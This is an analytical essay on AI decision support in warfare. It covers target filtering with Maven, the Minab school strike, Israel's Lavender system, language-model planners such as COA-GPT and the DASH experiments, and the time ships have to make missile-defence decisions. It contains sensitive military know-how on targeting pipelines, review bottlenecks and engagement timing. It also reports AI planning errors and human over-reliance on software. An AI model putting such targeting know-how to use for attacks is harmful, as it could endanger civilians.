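2. Detection software marks anything that resembles the objects in its training data, such as a truck in a video frame.
3. Fusion software matches reports that seem to concern the same object, so that a truck on video, a radar echo and a radio signal become one entry on a map.
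4. A scoring program gives each entry a number for how closely it matches a target.
5. The program drops entries that score below a threshold and ranks the rest.
6. A person reviews the list and decides which entries to put forward for attack.

An early mistake can look convincing later. If the fusion software attributes an artillery battery's radio signal to a milk lorry parked nearby, the lorry gets a high score, and the reviewer sees an entry that two sensors appear to confirm.

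The ranking can also act as a second threshold. If the list has 160 entries and the reviewers have time for 100, they never look at the last 60, although nobody decided to discard them.

### What the threshold trades away

Suppose the division at the river is looking for enemy artillery on the far bank. In one day its sensors pick up 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are artillery, and the software scores each from 0 to 100. Some guns score low because they are under camouflage nets, and some lorries score high because they carry long pipes. With invented figures, three possible thresholds give these results:

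| Threshold | Artillery found | Artillery missed | Other vehicles flagged | Share of list that is artillery | Review time at 2 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 60 | 40 | 99 | 38% | 5 hours |
| 70 | 80 | 20 | 495 | 14% | 19 hours |
| 50 | 95 | 5 | 1,980 | 5% | 69 hours |

Lowering the threshold from 90 to 50 finds 35 more guns but adds nearly 1,900 vehicles that are not guns. The best setting depends on the consequences of each kind of error. A division about to cross under fire might accept a long list, while one firing into a town would want a high threshold and a careful review.

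The quality of the list also depends on how rare the targets are. If a share π of all objects are real targets, and the software flags a share *h* of those and a share *f* of everything else, the share of the list that is real is

π*h* / (π*h* + (1 − π)*f*).

At a threshold of 90, *h* is 0.6 and *f* is 0.01. With 100 guns among the 10,000 vehicles, the list is 38% artillery. With 10 guns and the same threshold, it is 6% artillery. Software that did well on a test range full of tanks can therefore do badly over a city, where targets are a smaller share of the vehicles.

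At a threshold of 90, the division commander's reviewers can count the 99 false entries because each is on the list, but they can't see the 40 missed guns among the 9,841 discarded vehicles. He learns of those guns when they fire. He could have his staff check a random sample of the discards, but checking 500 would take about 17 hours and find two guns on average. About one such sample in eight would contain none. If engineers then retrain the software only on cases that people have reviewed, the training data will include no examples of the guns it missed.

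Real detection software has made plenty of errors of both kinds. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, cites Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. In that data, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts, and less than 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. The figures are old, and a single accuracy rate doesn't show whether the software overlooked targets or invented them. A Ukrainian drone developer told Livingstone that automatic targeting catches less than half of the targets in the war in Ukraine because they are all camouflaged.

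### The Maven Smart System

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to find objects in drone video. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over as the main contractor. The Maven Smart System, a software platform that grew out of the project, reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, according to CSIS. Palantir says the number doubles every six months, which would mean about 80,000 users a year later.

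US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, connected the platform to 179 data sources in 2024. Computer-vision models draw yellow boxes around possible targets in live video, and the platform shows them on one map with radar, intercepted signals and documents. Analysts used to carry printouts between terminals that could not exchange data. A user can now check the models' labels, select a target, compare the aircraft or missiles that could hit it, and order the strike from the same screen.

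Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, were added later. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the US agency that analyses satellite imagery, says that they can find patterns over time in thousands of detections. Analysts can also question them in ordinary English and use them to summarise intelligence reports. An anonymous official at the same agency credits them with a fivefold increase in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold increase from computer vision. It is unclear which steps these figures cover or whether they are based on measurements.

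Until 2026 the language model in Maven was Anthropic's Claude. Its part in choosing targets is disputed. The New York Times (2026) wrote that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest. According to Hvylya, the Washington Post reported that Maven and Claude together suggested targets, ranked them by importance and supplied their coordinates. These roles may differ little in practice, since a reviewer given a point of interest with coordinates and a high rank has most of what they need to call it a target.

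A language model can also invent things. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, cite a benchmark on which leading models made up answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. The benchmark dates from 2025 and asked for facts from memory, which is harder than summarising a report the model has in front of it. They complain more broadly that the Pentagon adopts such models faster than it can test them. The problem grew when the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic over limits on the use of Claude, and President Trump ordered agencies to stop using the model within six months. In May 2026 the Pentagon raised the number of AI suppliers cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight. A replacement for Claude may summarise differently and leave out different details, so what testers learned about Claude may not apply to it.

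### Operation Epic Fury

The United States began its air campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, on 28 February 2026. In Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, says Maven supported strikes on 13,000 targets in 38 days. That is an average of about 340 a day, though the first day had more than 1,000. According to Defense One (2026), Admiral Charles Cooper, the head of Central Command, said AI could help his planners do hours or days of work in seconds.

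The strike count has some support from outside Stanley's office. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* gives the same total from a White House accounting of 8 April. Al-Monitor (2026) quotes a CSIS estimate of 300 to 500 targets a day once the campaign had settled down. That estimate is consistent with the total, although CSIS may have drawn on the same official figures.

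Nobody outside the government has confirmed how much time Maven saved, or how many of the 13,000 targets it found. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to tell Al-Monitor how the system had performed, and the Pentagon declined to give Breaking Defense examples of the software's output. The Pentagon did release figures showing that classified use rose by 89% in a month, and that the peak daily number of tokens, the word fragments that language models process, rose about 45-fold to some 20 billion. Staffs clearly used the software heavily, but they might have done so even if it were only moderately useful.

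Comparisons with earlier wars don't settle how much Maven raised the tempo. CSIS calls the first day's 1,000 targets a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. Kane and Chaudhry say the tempo was more than double that of the opening of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If the Americans managed about 400 targets a day in 2003, then 1,000 is not ten times what was possible without Maven. The number of aircraft and missiles also limits the number of strikes, and many fixed sites had probably been in American databases for years before the war. The 20 people who matched a cell of 2,000 from 2003 did so in exercises in 2023 and 2024.

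### The school at Minab

One of the sites in the database was the Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, in southern Iran. Two Tomahawk missiles hit it on the first day of the war. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* puts the dead at more than 150, including at least 123 children. Other counts go as high as 175.

The building had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guards compound. According to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, walls and separate entrances divided it from the compound by about 2017, and commercial satellite images from the following year showed bright paint and a football field. An American intelligence analyst noted changes at the site in 2019, but stored the note in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which continued to list the site as a military facility.

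A Pentagon inquiry has linked the strike to the use of AI, according to a Bloomberg investigation based on more than two dozen current and former officials and relayed by The Free Press Journal and several other outlets. People involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or contradictory intelligence. They also blamed outdated information, a rushed process and cuts to the teams that work to prevent civilian harm. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that no member of those teams had reviewed the site. As of October 2026, the Pentagon had not published the inquiry's report and said the inquiry was still going on, although officials said it had been all but complete for months.

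The inquiry did not conclude that the software chose the school. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* says there is no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or decided independently to attack it. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". An earlier report, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, called the initial rush to blame AI mistaken. The two accounts are compatible, because people put the wrong label in the database and failed to correct it, and other people then relied on a program to catch the error.

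Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, also holds the Pentagon responsible. She lists two earlier American strikes in Afghanistan, one on a medical facility in 2015 that killed at least 42 people and one in 2021 that killed ten civilians. Both happened before language models were part of Maven, so the Pentagon could clearly make such mistakes without them.

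Still, the tool may have removed a chance to catch this error. Staff used to spend hours preparing a list of proposed targets, but with Maven much of that work took minutes. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* adds that the administration's order for an overwhelming first assault shortened the time for finalising targets, so the administration largely created the shortage of time itself. A person who has an hour to review a site might look at a recent commercial image, but almost certainly won't with only a minute.

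Minab also shows that filtering can leave out facts about a target as well as whole objects. In the artillery example, the filter discarded vehicles with low scores. The Minab site was on the list, but a note saying that it had changed was missing. Fusion can only combine sources that somebody has connected, and a reviewer who sees a complete-looking entry built from more than 150 data sources has little reason to suspect that the one he needs isn't among them. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want an automatic check against public services such as Google Maps. Such a check might have caught this error with little effort.

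### Habsora and Lavender

The Israeli military uses two filtering tools that have drawn more criticism than Maven. Habsora, Hebrew for "the gospel", suggests buildings and other physical objects as targets, while Lavender suggests people. Most of what the public knows about their use comes from *+972 Magazine* and its Hebrew partner Local Call, whose main sources are unnamed intelligence officers.

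The best-known figure comes from a named general. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli military, said that his forces used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza and that a machine produced 100 in a day during the May 2021 operation. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) points out that he was counting targets produced, not airstrikes. He was also comparing peacetime years with days of fighting, when more people were presumably looking for targets.

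The claims about Lavender rest on the testimony of six anonymous intelligence officers, whom Abraham (2024) interviewed for *‘Lavender’*. All six had served in the war that began in October 2023. They said the system had at one point marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that in the first weeks the army let officers adopt its lists without examining the raw intelligence. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to make sure the target was a man. The officers also said the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. Some of the people it marked had only a loose connection to a militant group, or none.

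According to the account summarised by Fortune (2024), Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 based on how many characteristics they shared with known militants, and people with high scores became potential targets. Fortune could not verify this. Lavender's data reportedly included some civil defence workers, and if the builders counted them as militants, other people who lived and communicated like them would also have scored higher.

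Human Rights Watch (2024) examined the tools using public statements, interviews and material that the Israeli military had apparently put online by mistake. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* describes the organization's concern about the characteristics used to identify members of armed groups. Israeli military publications described methods that treat shared chat groups, or frequent changes of phone and address, as signs of membership. People who have fled their homes in a bombed city also change phones and addresses often. Human Rights Watch could not establish exactly which data Lavender used.

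Nobody has independently audited the 10% figure, which comes from an internal assessment that the officers described. If it was right and applied to the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people did not belong on it. A check that the target was male would have removed only the women among them. The figure also doesn't measure how many militants the system missed. Errors were probably more common among people just above the threshold, who are usually more doubtful cases than those at the top, so lowering the threshold to lengthen the list would have raised the error rate.

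The Israeli military rejects the reports. In an April 2024 statement, which the AI Incident Database reproduces from the Guardian, it called some of the claims baseless and attributed others to a flawed understanding of its directives and of international law. *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing*, which the IDF (2024) published that June and updated in October 2026, describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and states that a person's presence in it cannot by itself justify an attack. It also states that Habsora only suggests objects for an analyst to investigate. Under the procedure it describes, the analyst must check the suggestion independently, an authorised officer must approve the target, and an operational commander decides on each strike after assessing the expected harm to civilians.

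That reply mostly describes what the procedures require, while the officers described what they did, so both could be accurate. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds the accounts partly consistent, since in both a person approves what the machine proposes, and treats the main question as how much vetting follows the machine's initial output. The military's reply gives no figures for review time or errors, which would be the obvious way to refute the officers. For now, six people's first-hand testimony is better evidence of what they did than a rule requiring them to act differently, but it can't show how widespread the practice was.

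### The bottleneck moves to the reviewer

In a 2021 book, an Israeli officer writing as "Brigadier General Y.S." proposed a machine that would generate thousands of targets in wartime. Abraham identifies him as the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. He complains of a "human bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets. A filter removes only the bottleneck in finding them. Amoroso and colleagues noted that faster production of targets in Gaza left the approvers as the obstacle.

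If reviewers have *H* hours a day between them and the machine nominates *N* targets a day, they have *H*/*N* hours for each. Ten officers who each work eight hours can spend 48 minutes on each of 100 nominations. At 1,000 nominations, they have under five minutes. They can keep the 48 minutes only if the force finds 90 more officers, raises the threshold for nominating a target or lets most nominations wait. Shortening the reviews is the only option that has no immediate drawback, because the errors it lets through show up later, if at all.

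The same sum for Lavender gives the following:

| Time per person | Hours for 37,000 people | Working days for 50 officers at 10 hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 | less than 1 |
| 30 minutes | 18,500 | 37 |

So a half-hour review of everyone on the list was a large job but not an impossible one. Fifty trained officers could have done it in a little over five weeks, and the army didn't have to review everyone before it struck anyone. (The 37,000 is the number of people marked at the peak. How many of them officers reviewed, or the army attacked, is not public.)

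The officer who mentioned 20 seconds also told Abraham that he did "dozens of them every day", according to a fuller quotation in TRT World's *Israel's AI system 'Lavender' decides who lives and dies in Gaza*. At 20 seconds each, 90 people would take half an hour. He may have had many other duties, but on these figures the number of names didn't force him to be so quick. According to Fortune, the officers blamed both the length of the list and the low importance of most people on it. The low importance of the targets fits these figures better. Another officer, whom Common Dreams quotes as B., suggested that the checks had been different at first.

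Demand from political leaders also matters. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, repeats an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting two days into the war. The chief of staff reported 1,500 targets struck, Prime Minister Netanyahu asked why it wasn't 5,000, and the general replied that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets. Thirty-five days into the war, the army said it had attacked 15,000. Ben Daniel, a fierce critic of the war, concludes that AI supplied the means for destruction that the government already wanted. The sequence fits his view, but it would also fit if the army had lowered its standards for approving targets. The officers described lower standards too, and two of them said that early rules allowed the army to kill 15 or 20 civilians to hit one junior militant.

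A system that is more accurate than the analysts it replaces can still make more mistakes if it proposes many more targets. Analysts who proposed 50 targets a year and got one in ten wrong would make five errors, while a system that proposed 15,000 and got one in fifty wrong would make 300. The overall effect on civilians depends on what the force would have bombed without the system, and a government that wants "5,000 targets" might have settled for less carefully chosen ones.

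Maven raises the same difficulty at a higher speed. If each member of the 20-person cell from the exercises worked twelve hours a day, the cell would have 240 working hours, or about 14 minutes for each of 1,000 targets. Kane and Chaudhry cite a claim that Maven can now support 5,000 targets a day, which would leave less than three minutes for each. The cell sizes in the Iran war are not public, and staff had prepared many of the targets in advance. But Defense One also concludes from Minab that Maven lets the process run faster than people can validate its steps.

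After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A source told Bloomberg that they had already found some anomalies. Such a tool can direct the reviewers' time rather than only shorten it. If it flags 50 of the 1,000 targets, the same 20 people could spend nearly five hours on each of those, but they would have no time left for the other 950. The school at Minab would probably still have been among those 950 unless someone had first connected the tool to the system that held the 2019 note.

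## Automated planning and courses of action

Once a headquarters has a picture of the enemy, its staff has to work out what to do. In a large operation this planning can take hours or days, and armies hope software can shorten it too. Most of the public evidence on planning tools comes from experiments and wargames, whereas filtering tools such as Maven have already been used in a war.

### The planning sequence

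The US Army plans in seven steps, which it calls the military decision-making process. Software can now help with most of them, though often only in experiments:

| Step | What the staff does | What software can do |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt of mission | Reads the order and works out how much time it has | Summarise the order |
| Mission analysis | Lists the tasks, the limits and the forces available | Gather reports on fuel, ammunition and the enemy |
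| Course of action development | Drafts a few candidate plans | Draft dozens within seconds |
| Course of action analysis | Plays each plan through against likely enemy reactions | Check fuel, range and timing, and run simulations |
| Comparison | Weighs the plans against each other | Rank them |
| Approval | Puts the plans to the commander, who chooses one | Present the options |
| Orders | Writes the orders, sends them out and explains them | Draft the text |

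McDowell, Novoseller and colleagues (2024), in *Re-Envisioning Command and Control*, call the current planning process linear and time-consuming. A staff that analyses its options only after drafting them may spend an hour on a plan before finding that the vehicles would run out of fuel halfway. Software that calculates fuel during drafting would discard that plan immediately. McDowell and colleagues want to merge drafting and analysis this way, with officers correcting the software's drafts in plain language or on a map. The software would also keep preparing alternatives during the operation.

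### Language models and optimisers

In *COA-GPT*, Goecks (2024) describes an early language-model planner from the US Army Research Laboratory. The user enters the mission as text or images, the program adds excerpts from military doctrine, and the model drafts courses of action within seconds. The user can comment on a draft to get a new version. Goecks tested the planner in a militarised version of the computer game StarCraft II, against a human expert and other AI programs.

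In July 2026 the Army included COA-GPT in its largest experimental exercise, at Fort Irwin in California. According to the Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026), the tool could cut planning from days or hours to seconds. The laboratory published this claim five days before the exercise ended and gave no results. It also said that conveying a commander's intent to machines is a major difficulty when many soldiers and systems share the work.

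An optimiser starts from a mathematical description of the problem, which lists the possible choices, the constraints and a quantity to maximise. Suppose the brigade wants to destroy a radar and a bunker across the river and has one infrared-guided and one satellite-guided weapon. The invented chances of success are:

| | Radar | Bunker |
|---|---|---|
| Infrared-guided | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Satellite-guided | 0.7 | 0.5 |

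Sending the infrared weapon at the radar and the other at the bunker destroys 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4 targets on average. Swapping the targets destroys 1.3, so the optimiser picks the first plan. Twenty weapons and twenty targets can be paired in more than two quintillion ways, but an optimiser can find the best one without trying them all.

Now suppose that cloud over the radar cuts the infrared weapon's chance there to 0.1. The first plan is then worth only 0.6, while the second is still worth 1.3. If nobody has entered the weather, the optimiser still recommends the first. Somebody also has to translate the commander's wishes into mathematics for it. *Decoupled Travel Planning with Behavior Forest* (2026), which covers planning trips that must meet many conditions at once, lists a steep learning curve and trouble with ordinary language among the drawbacks of such solvers.

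Language models handle ordinary language well, but they may break a constraint that they correctly repeated a few lines earlier. *An LLM-Based Assistance System for Intuitive and Flexible Capability-Based Planning* (2026) reviews several ways of planning with them and finds that none formally guarantees that a plan meets its hard constraints. Even if a model satisfies each constraint 98% of the time, independently of the others, a plan with 30 constraints satisfies all of them only about 55% of the time.

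Tests on civilian puzzles show a similar decline. In *LexiCon* (2025), OpenAI's model o3 had to stack blocks in as few moves as possible. It found the best plan in 76% of problems with one constraint, 30% with three and none with ten. *ConstraintBench* (2026) compared six language models with Gurobi, a commercial optimiser. GPT-5.2 produced feasible vehicle routes 80% of the time but never the best ones. Of the feasible work schedules the models produced, 73% came within 1% of the optimum. The models rarely produced a feasible answer in project planning, which resembles a military operation more closely because tasks depend on each other and share resources. Developers have released stronger models since, and these probably score higher, but a high score does not guarantee that any particular plan will be good.

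Combining the two kinds of software is an obvious remedy. In *IFPV* (2026), several language-model agents draft a plan, a program checks hard constraints such as weapon range and ammunition, and a simulated enemy then tries to defeat the plan. Mission success was 19.4% higher, and the cost of the operation 41.7% lower, than when a language model wrote the plan in a single step. The program checks only the constraints that somebody has given it, so it could still miss the cloud over the radar.

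### The DASH experiments

The US Air Force ran three experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) in Las Vegas in 2025, each lasting about two weeks. Programmers built tools for one part of the job of a battle manager, who directs aircraft and other forces during a fight, and the Air Force compared the results with those of people working unaided.

The first experiment, in April, involved four companies, an in-house team, and American and Canadian battle managers. The tools had to work out which actions towards an object on the map, from attacking it to rescuing or resupplying it, were possible, permissible and desirable. The crews worked through one scenario with their usual equipment and then a similar one with the new software. Henley (2025) reports in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* that the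 average decision took a seventh of the time and that the software made errors about as often as people did. But the crews used the software second, so part of the gain may have come from practice.

In July, six companies and an in-house team built tools to choose the best available weapon system for a known target. Officials have since given several figures for how much faster the machines were. Major General Robert Claude, a member of the team behind the experiments, said that people produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes and the software produced ten in roughly eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) gives a 400-fold difference in plans per minute. If you count only response time, the difference is 120-fold.

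Collins (2026), in *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management*, quotes a third figure from Colonel John Ohlund, the team's director, who said that the machines made recommendations 16 times faster. He may have been averaging over all the tools, or including the time people spent using them. He also spoke of a 30-fold increase in the number of solutions, but two companies far exceeded that, each producing more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. An officer who spent a minute on each solution would need five hours for a single problem, so in practice he would read only the solutions the machine ranked highest.

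Accounts of the plans' quality also differ. Henley, in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, describes the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance", while the general told reporters that some of its plans would not work. His example, in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, was an infrared-guided weapon matched to a target in cloudy weather. Both accounts can be right, because people made mistakes too. One tool's recommendations were valid 70% of the time, though a single change to its algorithm would have raised that above 90%. At 70%, about one plan in a batch of three would be bad, and about 1,800 in a batch of 6,000.

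The third experiment, in September, produced the most quoted result. Six companies and an in-house team again built the tools, and the operators came from the United States, Canada and Britain. This time the task was to draft whole courses of action, such as plans for an airstrike, for aircraft whose home base was damaged, or for protecting a drifting warship. Evaluators judged whether each plan was viable and tactically valid, meaning roughly that it could work with the fuel, time and forces available. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the software took under a minute and the best tool scored 97%, while people took around 19 minutes and 48% of their plans passed.

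Those numbers compare the best of several tools with people in general. If each of the seven tools had an 85% chance of producing a workable plan, and evaluators scored 20 plans from each, there would be about a three in four chance that at least one tool scored 95% or more by luck. The Air Force has not said how many plans it scored or how the other tools did. The same official account also gives a figure of "up to 90% faster", which would mean the machines took almost two minutes instead of under one, so the speed figures probably come from different tools or tasks.

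The human operators were also working outside their specialty. Ohlund said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) that the organisers had deliberately chosen unfamiliar problems and put the operators under stress. Most of them knew air operations, and one junior participant had no experience with electronic warfare. They had about 20 pages of documents to learn beforehand, including tables of weapon performance, and under pressure they often forgot or misremembered the contents, while the software retained all of the same material.

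The company with the 97% tool had standardised the briefing's data, adjusted its spreadsheets and translated its written guidance into a form the software could use. The minute does not include that work. A force could prepare its weapon tables once and reuse them for months, but it would have to process new reports about the enemy during the battle. The simulation also did not fully handle weather, so people entered events such as closed airfields by hand.

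The organisers saw no hallucinations, but Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use. Drafting courses of action is also only one of 13 steps to an executable plan in the Air Force's own model. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, one of the operators, called some of the machine's plans "80% solutions" that gave her a good foundation. Her description is consistent with the 97%, because a workable plan can still need finishing.

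The results are good evidence that software can draft plans much faster than people, but weaker evidence that it drafts better ones, since an experienced staff working on a familiar problem might have scored far above 48%. Later experiments have not settled whether the software's plans are better. After a larger experiment in May 2026, Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the analysis was still under way and that "initial trends" again showed faster decisions. ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* concentrates on the operators' workload and a quicker way of buying software.

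### Wargames at the Army War College

Nguyen liked having a starting point to build on, but one produced by a machine nearly made a team lose a wargame at the US Army War College two months before the third DASH experiment. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes the game, held on 18 July 2025 for officers learning to work on the staff of an army headquarters in the Pacific. One team had Donovan, a Scale AI tool that ran the language model GPT-4o on a classified network. The organisers discouraged the team from using it at first, but the players turned to it as soon as they were allowed.

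Donovan's first plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The software saved the team some drafting time at the beginning, but the team then lost half an hour of play building on the plan before noticing the problem. Even then, one player defended the plan by saying, "The machine said it was okay."

The second case comes from an exercise on 1 July, in which the students, who were Army strategists, had to propose an American response to a Chinese cyberattack. None of their proposals considered Taiwan, and Donovan did not mention it. Wilcox and Metcalf think this illustrates a basic limit of such models, which they say can only extend patterns from existing data and cannot reason about anything unprecedented. The case is too weak to support that, because Taiwan is a familiar concern in American policy towards China, and the students, who can reason about new situations, missed it too.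 A simpler explanation is that neither the scenario nor their papers mentioned Taiwan. The students also did not just follow Donovan, since their final proposal was much less aggressive than its first recommendation.

Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal. They had one game of each kind and used an older model. Still, the first case shows how a staff can lose time that would not show up in a measurement of the software's speed. Wilcox and Metcalf recommend that planners think about a problem before giving it to a machine. This would take a few minutes but give the staff something to compare with the machine's answer.

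### Agent Network and Svod

The United States and Russia are both moving such tools towards operational use. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, a priority project in its AI strategy, with its Pacific, Southern and European commands. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, AI agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders within seconds. Palantir and a smaller company, Lumbra, supply the technology. The department states that the system "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and promises rigorous testing.

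Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) reports doubts about such tools. Vishal Sikka, a former senior executive at the software company SAP, has argued that language models can do only a limited amount of computing for each word fragment, so they are bound to get some complex tasks wrong. His argument applies to a model working alone. An agent can pass a difficult routing problem to an optimiser, but it may describe the problem incorrectly. An unnamed defence official outside the programme raised a more practical concern, saying that many offices were building their own agents and that governing all of them would be nearly impossible. If two agents use different fuel reports, for example, a staff may get incompatible plans within seconds of each other and have to find out why.

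Project Ploughshares' *The Autonomous Conductor?* describes Russia's system, Svod, as a way to combine data from drones, other sensors and battlefield reports into one picture for commanders and forward units. Svod appears less centralised than what the United States has tried to build. United24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet relaying an analysis in Forbes, reported in January 2026 that Russia was preparing to deploy Svod to make up for rigid top-down command, slow decisions and a shortage of experienced junior officers.

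So far Svod seems to be more of an information system than a planner. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* finds that Russian software for analysing text, which higher-level decision support depends on, is still immature, and that formal authority stays with human commanders. In 2022, Russian units stopped when their plans failed and they had to ask for new ones. Svod could show a junior officer a way around an obstacle, but if he still needs permission to take it, he will still have to wait.

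### Whether faster planning raises tempo

Suppose the brigade at the river now gets an order to put its whole force across. Its staff needs six hours to plan and write orders, the division needs two to approve the plan, and the battalions need four to move up. Software cuts the planning to one hour and changes nothing else:

| Stage | Hours without software | Hours with software |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and orders | 6 | 1 |
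| Approval by the division | 2 | 2 |
| Movement to the river | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 12 | 7 |

Planning is six times faster, but the brigade is ready only 1.7 times sooner. In general, if planning takes a share *s* of the total time and becomes *k* times faster, the whole operation becomes faster by a factor of

1/((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*).

With *s* at one half, the factor can never exceed 2, even if planning takes no time. Cutting planning time from six hours to one saves five hours, and cutting it from one hour to one second saves only one more. The difference between a tool that is 16 times faster and one that is 400 times faster therefore hardly matters here. Saving the first five hours could matter a great deal, for instance if enemy reinforcements will arrive in ten hours.

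The table assumes that the battalions can move as soon as they have their orders, but McDowell and colleagues give a reason to doubt this. They suggest that armies repeat, discuss and restate ideas so much when planning because these habits help people under stress to understand the plan and trust each other. New technology often replaces these habits. A battalion commander who has followed six hours of planning knows why his unit crosses second and which road belongs to his neighbour. If he and the others now need two hours of questions and rehearsal to learn that, the total rises from seven hours to nine. The brigade still saves three hours, but that is much less than one would expect from the speed of the software.

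Planning software may not increase tempo when a staff plans the next operation during the current one. Suppose a brigade's battalions need ten hours to fight, refuel and regroup before they can attack again. If planning and approval take eight hours without software, the plan is ready before the troops are, so cutting that time to three hours doesn't let them attack any sooner. It does mean that the staff can start planning at hour seven instead of hour two, using reports that are five hours more recent.

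A headquarters can also waste the gain by changing its plan too often. Battalions that need four hours to reach the river cannot follow a plan that changes every hour. Calculation may also be a small part of planning a campaign. Hochfellner (2026), in *Operational Art In The Digital Age*, points out that reinforcing one line of operations can exhaust a force elsewhere, while waiting preserves its strength but loses tempo. Software can calculate the fuel needed for either choice, but someone still has to decide which risk to accept.

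### Smaller staffs

If software drafts the plans, a headquarters might need fewer people. An article in War on the Rocks argues for cutting the staff who produce information, such as the officers who collect data, assemble briefings and maintain running estimates, each section's continuously updated assessments. The officers who coordinate the work and are accountable for it would mostly stay. A smaller headquarters also needs less equipment and gives off fewer radio signals, which would help with the dispersal the UK Ministry of Defence wants.

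A larger staff also creates more work, because each new specialty has to coordinate with the others. Twelve sections have 66 possible pairings, and six have 15. Not every pair needs to coordinate, but a smaller staff might plan somewhat faster even before it installs any software.

The same article takes seriously the reply that spare people help a headquarters survive a cut network or the loss of a section chief in a crisis. Suppose a plan needs five kinds of specialist, and each officer has a 30% chance of being asleep, wounded or out of contact at any moment. With three officers of each kind, all five specialties are covered 87% of the time, compared with 17% if there is only one of each. Software can fill some of the gaps, but it may fail in the same attack that cuts off the officers.

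This calculation treats the officers' misfortunes as independent, but one missile could kill all fifteen if they work in the same tent. Redundancy is therefore a better argument for spreading a staff over several places than for keeping a large one together. A force could spread its staff out and still cut the people who mainly assemble slides. It would have to keep experienced planners, because a staff without them could not finish the machine's plans, as the operators in Las Vegas had to, or carry on when the software stopped.

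Wilcox and Metcalf think current AI agents do not yet justify a major reorganisation of staffs. The War on the Rocks article proposes that the Pentagon first test alternative designs in one headquarters. To settle the argument, such a trial would have to cut the network and remove a few key officers without warning, then compare how long the small staff and an ordinary one took to issue orders their battalions could carry out.

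## Delegating weapon control

Officers can change or reject a machine's plan before anyone acts on it, but they can't always do the same with a weapon's actions. A ship's crew may have less than thirty seconds between detecting a missile and its arrival, so the captain has to decide beforehand how much the ship's defences may do by themselves. Drone units face a similar choice, because a pilot who loses the radio link to jamming can no longer control the drone. An operator with too many machines to attend to has the same problem even when every link works.

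### The time a missile leaves

A ship's radar cannot see a low-flying missile until it comes over the horizon. If the radar stands *h*₁ metres above the water and the missile flies at *h*₂ metres, that happens at a distance of about

*R* = 4.12 × (√*h*₁ + √*h*₂) kilometres.

A radar mounted at a height of 16 metres can first detect a missile flying at a height of 4 metres when it is about 25 km away. At 300 metres a second, just under the speed of sound, the missile arrives 82 seconds later.

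The crew can use only part of that time. Suppose the ship has to hit the missile at least 5 km out, its interceptor flies at 1 km a second, and the radar and computer need 10 seconds to establish a track and aim. If *v* is the missile's speed in kilometres a second, the time left for a decision is

(*R* − 5)/*v* − 5 − 10 seconds.

With these invented figures, four attacks compare as follows:

| Missile | Where the radar is | Distance at detection | Time to impact | Time left to decide |
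|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, 300 m/s | On the ship | 25 km | 82 s | 51 s |
| Low, 900 m/s | On the ship | 25 km | 27 s | 7 s |
| Low, 900 m/s | On an aircraft at 3,600 m | 255 km | 284 s | 263 s |
| High, 1,700 m/s | On the ship | 200 km | 118 s | 100 s |

If each approval takes 15 seconds, an operator can approve three shots against the slow missiles but none against the fast missile in the second row.

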